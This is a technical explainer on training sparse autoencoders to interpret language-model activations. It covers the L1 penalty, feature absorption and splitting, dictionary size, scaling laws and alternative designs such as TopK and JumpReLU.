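A test of the model's behaviour shows what is lost at each end of the L1 penalty's range. Cunningham and colleagues used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which Pythia-410M should complete with "Bob". They replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa" in a second version, ran the model on it, and recorded the feature activations in layer 11 of the residual stream. They then copied some of these activations into the run on the original sentence and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the second version.

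Moving the predictions a given distance towards their target required copying fewer features with sparse dictionaries than with principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation. A dictionary trained with an L1 coefficient of zero had no such advantage. But dictionaries trained with larger coefficients captured less of the activations, so the predictions stayed further from their target even after many features had been copied. Some sparsity pressure is therefore necessary for the features to isolate the relevant information, but more of it leaves some of that information out.

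On synthetic data, researchers know the true features and can check whether an autoencoder recovers them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge as experimental evidence that an L1-penalised reconstruction can recover the features that generated the data. Heap and colleagues later found almost perfect recovery, provided that $\lambda$ was in the right range. An experimenter can vary $\lambda$ and the dictionary size, measure how close the decoder vectors come to the true directions, and pick the best setting. The same sweep on a language model can't be scored this way because the true features are unknown.

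### Feature absorption

Even when the dictionary has room for every feature, the penalty can distort a feature. Suppose a language model has a true feature for animals, with direction $d_A$, and one for elephants, with direction $d_E$. The directions are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when present. A token about a cat gives $d_A$, and a token about an elephant gives $d_A + d_E$ because elephants are animals.

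An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs both tokens exactly. On the elephant token, both features have an activation of 1, so the L1 norm is 2. But the SAE can replace the elephant feature's decoder vector with the merged direction $(d_A + d_E)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length one. The elephant feature then reconstructs the elephant token exactly with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ while the animal feature stays off, so the L1 norm falls from 2 to 1.41.

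This is feature absorption. The feature that seems to mean "animal" now means "animal, except elephant". A one-layer encoder can easily implement this exception. If its encoder row is $d_A - d_E$, the animal feature has value 1 on the cat token and $1 - 1 = 0$ on the elephant token.

Training can also get there gradually. Let the elephant feature take over a fraction $\delta$ of the animal direction, so that its decoder vector points along $d_E + \delta\, d_A$ and the animal feature fires at $1 - \delta$ on elephants. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1, and the L1 norm on an elephant token is

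$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2} .$$

This is 2 when $\delta = 0$, 1.62 when $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 when $\delta = 1$. It decreases continuously as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so a method that improves the weights in small steps moves towards full absorption.

Merging the two directions lowers the L1 penalty without worsening the reconstruction only because elephants are always animals. If the elephant direction sometimes appeared without the animal direction, the merged feature would add an animal component that was not there. No other feature in the example could remove it, because feature activations can't be negative.

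The elephant and animal directions are unlikely to be perpendicular in a real model, but this changes only how much merging them reduces the L1 penalty. If the cosine between the two directions is $c$, the merged feature has a penalty of $\sqrt{2 + 2c}$, which is below 2 unless the directions are identical.

In the standard example of absorption in language models, from David Chanin and colleagues in 2024, an SAE feature that fires on words starting with S fails to fire on "short", where a more specific feature fires instead. The Arabic feature in A/1 has a similar gap at "al-". Bricken and colleagues found that another feature often explains such rare gaps, but did not test whether absorption was the cause.

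Absorption is hard to notice because the examples that activate a feature don't include the exceptions. The examples that activate an "animal" feature all fit that description, so someone using it to detect animals in text would discover that it misses elephants only by testing it on elephants. Reconstruction error doesn't help detect absorption either, because the error stays the same.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

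The elephant example compares two particular dictionaries. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet. He keeps the usual L1-penalised loss but leaves out the encoder and lets each activation take its best value, so the theory describes an ideal SAE.

For a pair of features, the main condition is short. Let $z_1$ be the activation of feature 1 and $\mu_1$ its average over all tokens, and rescale it as

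$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - \mu_1}{\mu_1},$$

so that $u_1 = -1$ when the feature is off. Now look only at the tokens where feature 2 is off, and note the lowest and highest values of $u_1$ on them. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two decoder vectors, then $-\cos\theta$ must lie between these two values. If it does not, a small change to the features lowers the loss, so the dictionary was not optimal.

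Suppose that feature 1 has strength 1 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest, regardless of feature 2's strength. Its average is 0.1, so $u_1$ is −1 when the feature is off and $(1 - 0.1)/0.1 = 9$ when it is on. Since $-\cos\theta$ always lies between −1 and 9, the pair is allowed at any angle. L1-penalised dictionaries can therefore contain sparse, independent features.

Now let feature 1 be "labrador" and feature 2 be "dog". When "dog" is off, "labrador" is always off too, so $u_1$ can only be −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two features have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a feature for dogs and one for labradors that fires only when the dog feature does. It can instead contain features that don't fire together, either one for each breed (feature splitting) or one for labradors and another for all other dogs (absorption).

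Dorrell checked this on an L1-penalised SAE trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. Among the 3,700 features that were active often enough to test, none of the 14 million pairs broke the condition. To check that violations were possible, he ran the same SAE on text unlike its training data. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code did. Most violating pairs were nested. On French text, for example, a feature for French loan words fired whenever a grammatical feature for words like "as" did.

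The test suggests that a real SAE with a one-layer encoder comes close enough to the ideal for the theory to apply. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that passes may still not be optimal. The result also means that when a dictionary contains no general feature with a specific one nested inside it, the cause may be the loss rather than the language model. Dorrell concludes that feature splitting is probably not evidence that neural networks lack hierarchies.

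Similar conditions apply to features missing from the dictionary. If the dictionary has a feature for dogs but none for labradors, and labradors are always dogs, the optimal dog feature must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are at right angles. No additional feature can lower the loss if the reconstruction error on every token has length at most $\lambda/2$, the same threshold as in the one-feature case. (Dorrell writes the penalty as $2\lambda$, so his threshold is $\lambda$.)

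The theory also accounts for a curiosity. In Gemma 2, Sun and colleagues found SAE features that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens and come in pairs with opposite directions. Suppose that the activations vary along a single line, with values $x_i$, and that the SAE rebuilds them almost exactly from a bias $b$. The L1 penalty is then proportional to

$$\sum_i |x_i - b| ,$$

which is smallest when $b$ is the median. If more than half the tokens have the lowest value, the median is that value, and one feature covers everything above it. Otherwise the median lies inside the range, and the SAE needs one feature for the values above it and another for those below. What looks like two opposite features can therefore be one variable that is rarely absent. The pairs vanished when Sun and colleagues used an activation function that allows negative values.

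### Is "the" in physics text a real feature?

Bricken and colleagues left open whether token-in-context features, such as one for "the" in physics text, come from the SAE or from the transformer. The transformer may use a compositional code, which builds combinations from reusable parts, and the SAE may merge those parts into single features. Or the transformer may use a local code, which gives each combination its own unit.

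The arithmetic from the elephant example makes it plausible that the SAE merges features. If the two directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, separate features incur an L1 penalty of 2 on the word "the" in a physics paper, and a merged feature incurs 1.41. But "the" also occurs outside physics, and physics papers contain other words, so the SAE must keep both separate features and add a third for the combination. Absorption reduces the L1 penalty without taking up another place in the dictionary, whereas this kind of merging needs one. Merging should therefore become more common as dictionaries grow, and it does, but a larger dictionary would also have more room for real combinations.

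The L1 penalty could produce a "the in physics" feature even if the transformer has no such feature, so finding one in the SAE is not evidence that the transformer has it. If the SAE created it by merging separate features, a better training method could recover them from the same transformer.

The argument for a local code in the transformer is that it allows sharper predictions. Bricken and colleagues add that MLP layers are well suited to detecting combinations of tokens, and some combinations are clearly worth representing. For example, "die" is an article in German but relates to death or dice in English, so a feature for "die" in general would be of little use.

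The predictions of the narrower features fit this view. In A/0, the feature for "the" in mathematical text favours general nouns such as "remainder" and "theorem". In the larger dictionary A/2, a feature for abstract algebra and topology favours "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory favours "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". However, adding the separate effects of "the" and physics would also put physics nouns at the top of the list, so telling the explanations apart requires knowing whether the combination has an effect beyond that sum. The decoder vector for "the in physics" should lie in the plane of the vectors for "the" and for physics if the SAE merely merged two directions, but partly outside it if the transformer has a separate direction for the combination.

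Toy data allow a cleaner test because the experimenter chooses the true features. According to *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, SAEs learned combinations of the true features instead of the features themselves. This largely persisted even when 75% of the training examples contained only one true feature.

A reader who replied to the post disagreed that this was a failure, because an SAE is trained only on the data points, and nothing in those points identifies the experimenter's chosen directions as the true ones. In two of the datasets, the directions of greatest variation were at 45° to the chosen ones, and the SAE learned directions that fit the data. The objection also applies to language models. Activations alone may not be enough to determine whether "the in physics" is one feature or two. If they aren't, the answer has to come from how the rest of the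 model uses them.

The circle formed by the days of the week raises the same problem. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom question whether separate SAE features for each day represent it well. They describe SAEs as biased towards a local code, whereas a compositional one might be more flexible and so more useful to the language model. The L1 penalty favours seven features, one for each day, over four that describe the circle. If each day has its own feature, a day's point on a circle of radius 1 adds 1 to the penalty. If the dictionary instead has features for the positive and negative directions of two perpendicular axes, a point at angle $\theta$ adds $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which is up to 1.41.

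### Is sparser better?

Absorption and merging make the code sparser but the features harder to interpret. This contradicts a common assumption behind the L1 penalty, that sparser features are more interpretable. The assumption does hold when the code is dense. Cunningham and colleagues trained a dictionary with an L1 coefficient of zero, and it was no better than principal components at isolating what the model used.

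At the sparse end it fails, because the SAE has too few active features for what is on the token. Suppose that only one feature may fire, and consider the feature for some property A. A second property, B, is also present on 20% of the tokens with A, and both have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. A decoder vector that points exactly along A leaves all of B unexplained on those tokens. Tilting it towards B by an angle $\varphi$ reduces this error, at the price of a small error on the other 80%. The average error is

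$$0.8 \sin^2\varphi + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\varphi),$$

which is smallest at $\varphi \approx 13°$. The direction now contains about 0.23 of B. Projecting onto it gives a weak positive value on tokens with B alone, which is the pattern that Bricken and colleagues suspected when they found that weak activations fit the interpretations less well.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained SAEs at four levels of sparsity, which lets us check this on real models. A higher absorption score below means less absorption. The removal score measures how well one can switch off features that track an accidental correlation while keeping those that matter for the task. All the figures are for SAEs trained without masking.

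| L0 | Absorption score, Pythia-160M | Absorption score, Gemma-2-2B | Removal score, Pythia-160M | Removal score, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 90.8 | 19.8 | 22.8 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 97.4 | 25.8 | 23.0 |
| 80 | 94.7 | 99.0 | 20.1 | 31.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 99.2 | 8.4 | 28.5 |

Absorption is worst in the sparsest SAEs of both models. The removal score is highest at an intermediate L0, 40 for Pythia and 80 for Gemma. These SAEs fix the number of active features instead of using an L1 penalty, and they were trained on the residual stream with only 4,096 features. The results therefore don't establish the best L0 for an MLP layer, but they are evidence against making a dictionary as sparse as possible, and Narayanaswamy and colleagues call sparsity "an imperfect proxy for interpretability".

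### Replacing the penalty

Most replacements for the L1 penalty deal with shrinkage by separating whether a feature is active from how strongly it is active. A plain SAE handles the two together. With a ReLU encoder, a negative bias that keeps a feature off on weak inputs also lowers its activation on strong inputs by the same amount.

Gated SAEs, which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, compute two numbers for each feature. One is a gate $g_i$, and the other is a strength $s_i$:

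$$f_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(s_i) & \text{if } g_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate. It still influences which features are active, but each feature's strength can take the value that best reconstructs the input. An extra loss term penalises poor reconstruction from the gate values alone, because the on-off step passes no gradient back to the gate.

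In a JumpReLU SAE, the encoder computes a single value $z_i$ for each feature and compares it with a learned threshold $\theta_i$. If $z_i$ is above the threshold, the feature's activation is $z_i$. Otherwise it is zero. With $\theta_i = 1$, a value of 0.9 becomes 0 and 5 stays 5, whereas a ReLU with a bias of −1 would turn 5 into 4.

An L1 penalty would still shrink these activations, so JumpReLU needs a different penalty as well. In a design from January 2025 that it presents as preliminary, Anthropic uses

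$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\!\big(4\, f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2\big),$$

plus a small term that helps to prevent dead features. The function tanh rises steeply from 0 and then levels off at 1. An activation of 0.1 costs $0.38\,\lambda_S$, one of 0.5 costs $0.96\,\lambda_S$, and anything above 1 costs practically the same, so for strong features the penalty is close to a count of how many are active.

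We can find the shrinkage by setting the slope of this loss to zero for an isolated feature, as in the L1 case. With $\lambda_S = 20$, the default that Anthropic suggests, an activation of 1 shrinks by about 0.05 and an activation of 2 by 0.00002. Under Anthropic's earlier default of $\lambda = 5$ for the L1 penalty, every isolated feature's activation shrank by 2.5. Weak features still disappear. Keeping a strong feature adds 20 to the loss and leaving it out adds $a^2$, so keeping it lowers the loss only if its activation $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. For comparison, the average activation vector of a layer with 512 neurons has a length of about 22.6 at this scale.

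Moving the threshold slightly usually leaves the activation unchanged and otherwise makes it jump, so the exact gradient doesn't help gradient descent adjust the threshold. Anthropic instead uses a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial gradient when $z_i$ is close to the threshold and zero elsewhere. The strength of the penalty rises gradually from zero to its final value over the whole of training. At the start, the biases let roughly 10,000 features fire on each token, and the code becomes sparse as training proceeds.

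TopK SAEs keep only the $K$ largest activations on each token. In their basic form they have no penalty, so the loss gives no incentive to shrink the activations that remain. In the sweep above, keeping the two largest features gives an error of 1.25 (the last column) instead of 9.25. The user also chooses L0 directly, without having to search for the right $\lambda$. But every token gets the same number of features, although some may need many more than others. Near the end of a long DNA sequence, for instance, only one feature in A/1 is active. BatchTopK instead fixes the average number of features per token over a batch, so the number can vary between tokens.

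All of these designs still reward absorption. When the elephant feature absorbs the animal direction, the number of active features falls from two to one, so a penalty that counts features drops by half, compared with 29% for the L1 penalty. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees a place that another feature can use. Unlike L1, Anthropic's tanh penalty barely falls under partial absorption as long as both activations are large. This might help, because the penalty then does little to push an SAE that has already found the two separate features towards merging them. It isn't clear how much this matters in practice, since an SAE does not start from the true features.

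Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by using nested dictionaries, where the smaller ones must also reconstruct the input on their own. Suppose the animal feature is in the small dictionary and the elephant feature is only in the large one. On an elephant token, the small dictionary's squared error is 1 if the animal feature fires, because the elephant direction is missing, and 2 if it stays off. Turning the animal feature off for elephants therefore increases the small dictionary's error, which can outweigh the gain in sparsity.

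All the SAEs in the table above are of this type, so absorption is rarer in them but still occurs. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report that masking tokens during training reduced it further in the sparsest SAEs. At an L0 of 20, masking raised the absorption score (higher means less absorption) from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma. At an L0 of 80, it lowered Gemma's score from 99.0 to 97.3.

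As of 2026, researchers mostly train new SAEs without an L1 penalty on the activations. Narayanaswamy and colleagues include the L1 term in their general formula for the SAE loss, but note that implementations commonly use TopK or BatchTopK instead. The designs that the SAELens guide recommends omit the L1 term, as do the Qwen3 SAEs of He and colleagues. The L1 version remains useful for theory because its loss is simple enough to analyse.

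## What the size of the dictionary does

A larger dictionary and a smaller L1 penalty λ both improve an SAE's reconstruction, so their effects are easy to confuse. Bricken and colleagues' runs A/0 to A/5 isolate the effect of dictionary size by keeping λ the same while the dictionary grows from 512 features in A/0 to 4,096 in A/1, 16,384 in A/2 and 131,072 in A/5. As the dictionary grows, several narrower features replace single broad ones, which is called feature splitting.

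### Base64 at three sizes

Base64 writes binary data as letters, digits and two symbols. In A/0, one feature seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. In A/1, three features together cover roughly the same tokens. A/1/2357 fires mainly on letters, A/1/2364 mainly on digits, and A/1/1544 on strings that encode readable ASCII text. A/2 has many more base64 features.

Although the digits in such a string can be as random as the letters, a separate digit feature is useful because the tokeniser joins neighbouring digits. It splits "Bq89mp" into Bq, 89 and mp, never into Bq, 8, 9 and mp. A single-digit token is therefore evidence that the next character is not a digit. The logit weights fit this explanation. The letter and digit features make largely the same tokens more likely, but the digit feature has much lower weights for digits.

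The ASCII feature was harder to work out. The first clue was that it responds strongly to the token ICAgICAg. Base64 turns three bytes into four characters of six bits each. A space is the byte 00100000, so three spaces become 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000, which base64 writes as I, C, A and g. The token therefore stands for six spaces in a row. Bricken and colleagues then decoded the strings that most strongly activate each of the three features. Only those for A/1/1544 contained readable text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for beforehand.

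### Features that fire on a single token

Small dictionaries also contain features that fire strongly on every occurrence of one token, such as " P" at the start of a word, and on nothing else. These features are odd in an MLP layer because the residual stream carries each token's embedding past the layer to the output, so the transformer can learn what usually follows " P" without using any neurons.

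Bricken and colleagues think that the transformer has no general feature for " P" but many features for " P" in different contexts. A small dictionary has too few features to represent each of these separately, so it has one feature for what they share. In larger dictionaries, the researchers found " P" features that fire in different contexts and affect the logits differently.

They matched these features by hand, so it isn't clear how many single-token features split in this way. Some single-token features may just reflect the text rather than what the model learned, since the transformer with shuffled weights also produced many of them.

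### Why the splits don't form a tree

To trace features from one dictionary size to the next, Bricken and colleagues compared the features' activations using a masked cosine similarity. For each pair of features, they computed the cosine over only the tokens where the first fires, then over only the tokens where the second fires, and kept the larger value.

Suppose a broad feature fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a narrow one fires at strength 1 on 20 of those. Their cosine over all tokens is $20/\sqrt{100 \cdot 20} \approx 0.45$. Over only the 20 tokens where the narrow feature fires, their cosine is 1, so the masked measure gives a narrow feature inside a broad one a perfect score. Bricken and colleagues linked two features if their masked cosine was above about 0.4.

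*Towards Monosemanticity* traces three A/0 features for technical writing through the larger dictionaries, where the corresponding features distinguish between subjects, and between "the" and "a", which come before slightly different nouns. One A/2 feature, for "the" in machine-learning text, makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely as the next word.

Features both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the links between them don't form a tree, in which each narrow feature would come from a single broad one. This would be expected if text can be divided in more than one way. For example, if a small dictionary has one feature for "the" in technical writing and another for physics, a feature for "the" in physics papers in a larger dictionary belongs under both.

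### Is there a right number of features?

The dictionary size is a setting that the experimenter chooses, and Shi and colleagues distinguish it from the number of true features, which is unknown. One might worry that a dictionary of 4,096 features is simply wrong for a layer with 50,000 true ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the mismatch matters less than it seems. Their argument has three premises:

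1. There is an ideal set of true features, which dictionary learning would find if the dictionary could be as large as necessary.
2. Many true features come in clusters with similar directions, because they have similar effects on the output. Features for full stops in different contexts, for example, might all predict a space and a capital letter.
3. When the dictionary is too small, it covers each cluster with fewer, broader features instead of leaving clusters out.

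If these premises hold, dictionary size works like resolution. A small dictionary summarises the layer, a larger one adds detail, and neither has to match the true number of features.

The second premise has some support, since the decoder vectors of related features in A/0, A/1 and A/2 lie close together. The base64 features are consistent with the third premise. The first is a conjecture, and Bricken and colleagues themselves raise a reason to doubt it.

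A layer might represent some things as continuous families, such as a circle for the days of the week, instead of as separate directions. Suppose a variable can take any position on a circle of radius 1, and one feature at a time has to represent it. With $m$ evenly spaced directions, the worst squared error (ignoring the L1 penalty) is $\sin^2(\pi/m)$. This is 0.146 for 8 features, 0.038 for 16 and 0.010 for 32. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so the features can keep splitting indefinitely. In that case there is no correct number of features, but a larger dictionary still approximates the circle more closely.

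### What smaller dictionaries leave out

The third premise is easier to test. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by moving features between them, a method they call stitching (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025). They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

The basic test adds one feature from a larger SAE to the reconstruction of a smaller one. Suppose the activation vector contains 5 units of some direction, and the added feature supplies 5 units. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction lacked that direction, the squared error along it falls from 25 to 0. If the reconstruction already included all 5 units, it now has 10, and the error rises from 0 to 25.

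Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified the larger SAE's features by their decoder vectors. For GPT-2, they called a feature novel if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Adding novel features to the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error. The remaining features resembled ones already in the smaller SAE, so the researchers swapped them in for their counterparts.

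In this way, they moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288. Adding novel features increased L0 and swapping similar ones reduced it on average, but both changes improved the reconstruction on average. So the smaller SAEs had merged some features and missed others altogether, and the third premise is only partly right.

The cosine threshold is a rough guide, though. A direction made up equally of three perpendicular features has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of them, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE had all three.

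Larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet also contain features that smaller ones lack, including some for individual chemical elements. Templeton and colleagues report that finding a feature for a rarer concept takes a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer features as their dictionaries grew, and concluded that they had not found all of the one-layer transformer's features.

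A larger dictionary uses much of its extra space to split broad features into narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. If the language model uses the general category, the larger dictionary is worse at showing it.

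### Compound features

Some features in a large dictionary are combinations of features in a smaller one. For example, a feature for "the" in physics text may combine a feature for "the" with one for physics. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and each shape. A dictionary with nine can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square". This is sparser, because each coloured shape activates one feature instead of two, but it leaves no feature for "blue" or "square" alone. With ten colours and ten shapes, the combinations need 100 features instead of 20, so only a large dictionary has room for them.

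Leask and colleagues looked for compounds by training a meta-SAE, a second SAE whose inputs are the decoder vectors of the first. It approximates each decoder vector by combining a few directions it has learned. A feature for Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The meta-SAE's directions also resembled features from smaller SAEs.

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features can't be broken down further). They found that small dictionaries were incomplete and that the features in large ones were often compounds of simpler features, so making the dictionary larger is unlikely to produce a canonical set. The compounds are a stronger objection to the idea of resolution than the missing features are, because a higher-resolution picture still contains everything in the coarse one,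 while a dictionary of compounds may have lost the simpler features.

However, a feature whose direction can be broken down may still be a true feature. If the second premise is right and related features have similar effects on the output, a true feature for Einstein might point partly towards "scientist" and "Germany". The decoder vectors alone can't show whether the model also represents Einstein as a single feature.

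### Training against compounds

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, used the meta-SAE during training instead of afterwards. The two SAEs take turns. The meta-SAE learns to rebuild the main SAE's decoder vectors, and the main SAE pays a penalty for vectors that are easy to rebuild. For decoder vector $d_i$ and its reconstruction $\hat{d}_i$, the penalty is

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

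The main experiment uses $\sigma^2 = 1$, so a perfect reconstruction gives a penalty of 1 and a squared error of 1 gives a penalty of 0.37.

Levinson trained a main SAE and a meta-SAE on the residual stream of GPT-2 Large, using BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty. The main SAE had 20,480 features, with an average of 64 active, and the meta-SAE had 1,800. Levinson compared the result with an ordinary SAE of the same size.

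| Measure | Ordinary SAE | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average co-occurrence of feature pairs | 0.00227 | 0.00210 (−7.5%) |
| Description score | 0.230 | 0.248 (+7.6%) |
| Reconstruction error | 0.097 | 0.106 (+9.3%) |
| Increase in the language model's loss | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Co-occurrence here is the size of the correlation between two features' on-off patterns. The description score measures how well a language model could use a feature's description to tell real examples from altered ones. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

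Features can become more specific without a larger dictionary. The ordinary SAE had one feature for the word "too", but with the penalty, one feature covered "too hot" and another covered "me too". A feature for "let" split into three, for suggestions, changes of topic and permission.

The improvement is small, however. Only 51.6% of matched features got a better description score. The original "too" feature scored 0.727, higher than either replacement (0.681 and 0.174). Levinson trained four more ordinary SAEs to measure random variation, with an average co-occurrence of about 0.00215. Compared with that average, the reduction is only about 2%, a difference the paper does not explain. A stronger penalty made co-occurrence worse. On Gemma 2 9B, the same settings raised the description score by 8.6%, but Levinson had not trained those SAEs to convergence and treats the result as tentative.

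### Loss recovered at the same λ

A/5 has 32 times as many features as A/1 and recovers 94.5% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction, compared with 79% for A/1. Both use the same λ, so the improvement does not come from a weaker penalty. The missing share falls from 21% to 5.5%. If it shrinks by the same proportion each time the dictionary doubles, each doubling removes just under a quarter of what was missing, but two dictionaries are too few to show whether it does.

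Changing the dictionary size at a fixed λ can also change L0, as it did in the stitching experiment, so part of the gain may come from a different number of active features.

At equal L0, a larger dictionary has an advantage even if its features are no better, because each active feature can carry more information. It takes 12 bits to specify one of 4,096 features and 17 bits to specify one of 131,072. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which an infinitely large dictionary could have a direction for every possible activation vector and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, without finding any structure.

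An SAE can score well on recovered loss and still make the model much worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the usual measure. But when its reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Comparing this SAE with A/5 is slightly unfair to A/5, because Gao and colleagues replaced the residual stream, and setting that to zero does far more damage than removing one MLP layer.

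### Scaling laws

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 Small and models in the GPT-4 family. TopK fixes the number of active features, $k$, so they could change size and sparsity separately. For a dictionary of $m$ features on GPT-4, they fitted the reconstruction error, as a share of the error from always predicting the average, with

$$L(m,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017 \ln m - 0.042 \ln k \,\ln m} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}.$$

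The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second depends only on $k$, so it is the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| Dictionary size | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With a dictionary of 131,072 features, quadrupling the number of active features reduces the error more than making the dictionary eight times as large. Enlarging the dictionary helps more when more features are active. Each doubling reduces the first term by 11% with 32 active features and by 14% with 128.

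Gao and colleagues had not expected their formula to include an error that remains however large the dictionary gets. They suggest that it may come from noise or some other kind of structure in the activations. An infinite dictionary could reconstruct everything, so this error can't be a strict limit, and the formula only describes the range they tested.

Larger dictionaries also need more training data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $m^{0.65}$. Doubling the dictionary therefore takes about 57% more tokens, and since each token takes about twice as much compute to process, the total compute roughly triples. Larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active features.

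Scores on several tests of feature quality also generally improved with dictionary size. In one test, Gao and colleagues checked whether any single feature could predict the answer in each of 61 classification tasks. Having more features active at once improved these predictions up to a point, but made features harder to explain as simple patterns of tokens.

These results may be too optimistic for L1-penalised SAEs. With 128 active features, reconstruction improved faster with dictionary size for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs.

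Templeton and colleagues used an L1 penalty, with $\lambda = 5$, to train dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. They trained on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because it is narrower than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with. All three dictionaries had fewer than 300 active features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance.

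In smaller experiments, Templeton and colleagues varied the number of features and training steps to find the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. As computation increased, the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Choosing the balance this way assumes that the training loss at $\lambda = 5$ is a good guide to quality, and they say they have little confidence that this measure is optimal.

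A larger dictionary can also do worse. In 2026, He and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B. On attention outputs, the larger dictionaries preserved the model's predictions less reliably at the same L0. They suspect that increased feature splitting and absorption is the cause, but did not test this.

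### Choosing size and λ together

The dictionary's size and λ also interact to determine whether an extra feature represents a new concept or splits an existing feature.

The new concept has strength 5 and occurs on 0.1% of tokens. As with any isolated feature, learning it lowers the average loss by $0.001\,(5 - \lambda/2)^2$.

The existing feature covers two equally common kinds of token, which together make up 1% of the text. Both have strength 5, and the cosine between their directions is $c = 0.8$. A single feature pointing midway between them leaves a squared error of $25(1-c)/2 = 2.5$ on each of these tokens. Splitting it removes this error but raises the activation slightly, so the average loss falls by

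$$0.01\left[2.5 - 5\lambda\left(1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1+c}{2}}\right)\right].$$

| λ | Gain from the new concept | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.015 |

Adding a new feature and splitting a common one are equally useful without a penalty, but splitting becomes more useful as λ rises. This is because the penalty applies to the new feature's whole activation, while splitting mostly replaces an activation that was already penalised. In this example, a strong penalty therefore makes the autoencoder use the extra space for finer versions of common features.

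For a given MLP layer, the best size depends on what the dictionary is for. A few thousand features may be enough for an overview of a layer with 512 neurons, but finding a rare concept may take many more. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes to see which works best for the task.

A sensible way to compare dictionary sizes is to train dictionaries with, say, 4, 16 and 64 times as many features as neurons, adjusting λ so that they all have the same L0. Repeating the comparison at a higher and a lower L0 separates the effect of size from that of sparsity. The larger dictionaries need more training data, or they may look worse only because they have not converged. Useful measures include loss recovered, whether each dictionary has a feature for each concept of interest, and whether that feature fires on all the relevant examples. Stitching can then show whether the next larger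 dictionary adds missing information or mostly repeats what the smaller one already captures.

Cost limits how far such a search can go. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with an expansion factor of 100 on an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, and thought it might cost more to train than the language model.

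## Dead features, loss spikes and runs that disagree

Some features stop firing during training and never start again, so a dictionary can represent less than its nominal size suggests. In A/1, 168 of the 4,096 features were dead, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Larger dictionaries lose more. When Gao and colleagues trained 2 million features on GPT-2 Small without any countermeasures, up to 90% of them died. Dead features still take up memory and computation, and the reconstruction is worse than it would be if they worked.

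### How a feature dies

Write $z_i = w_i \cdot \bar{x} + b_i$ for the value of feature $i$ before the ReLU, where $w_i$ is its encoder row and $b_i$ its encoder bias, and let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error. On a token where the feature fires, the slope of the loss with respect to its activation is

$$\lambda - 2\, d_i \cdot e .$$

Training lowers the activation whenever this slope is positive, which happens when the error contains less than $\lambda/2$ of the feature's direction.

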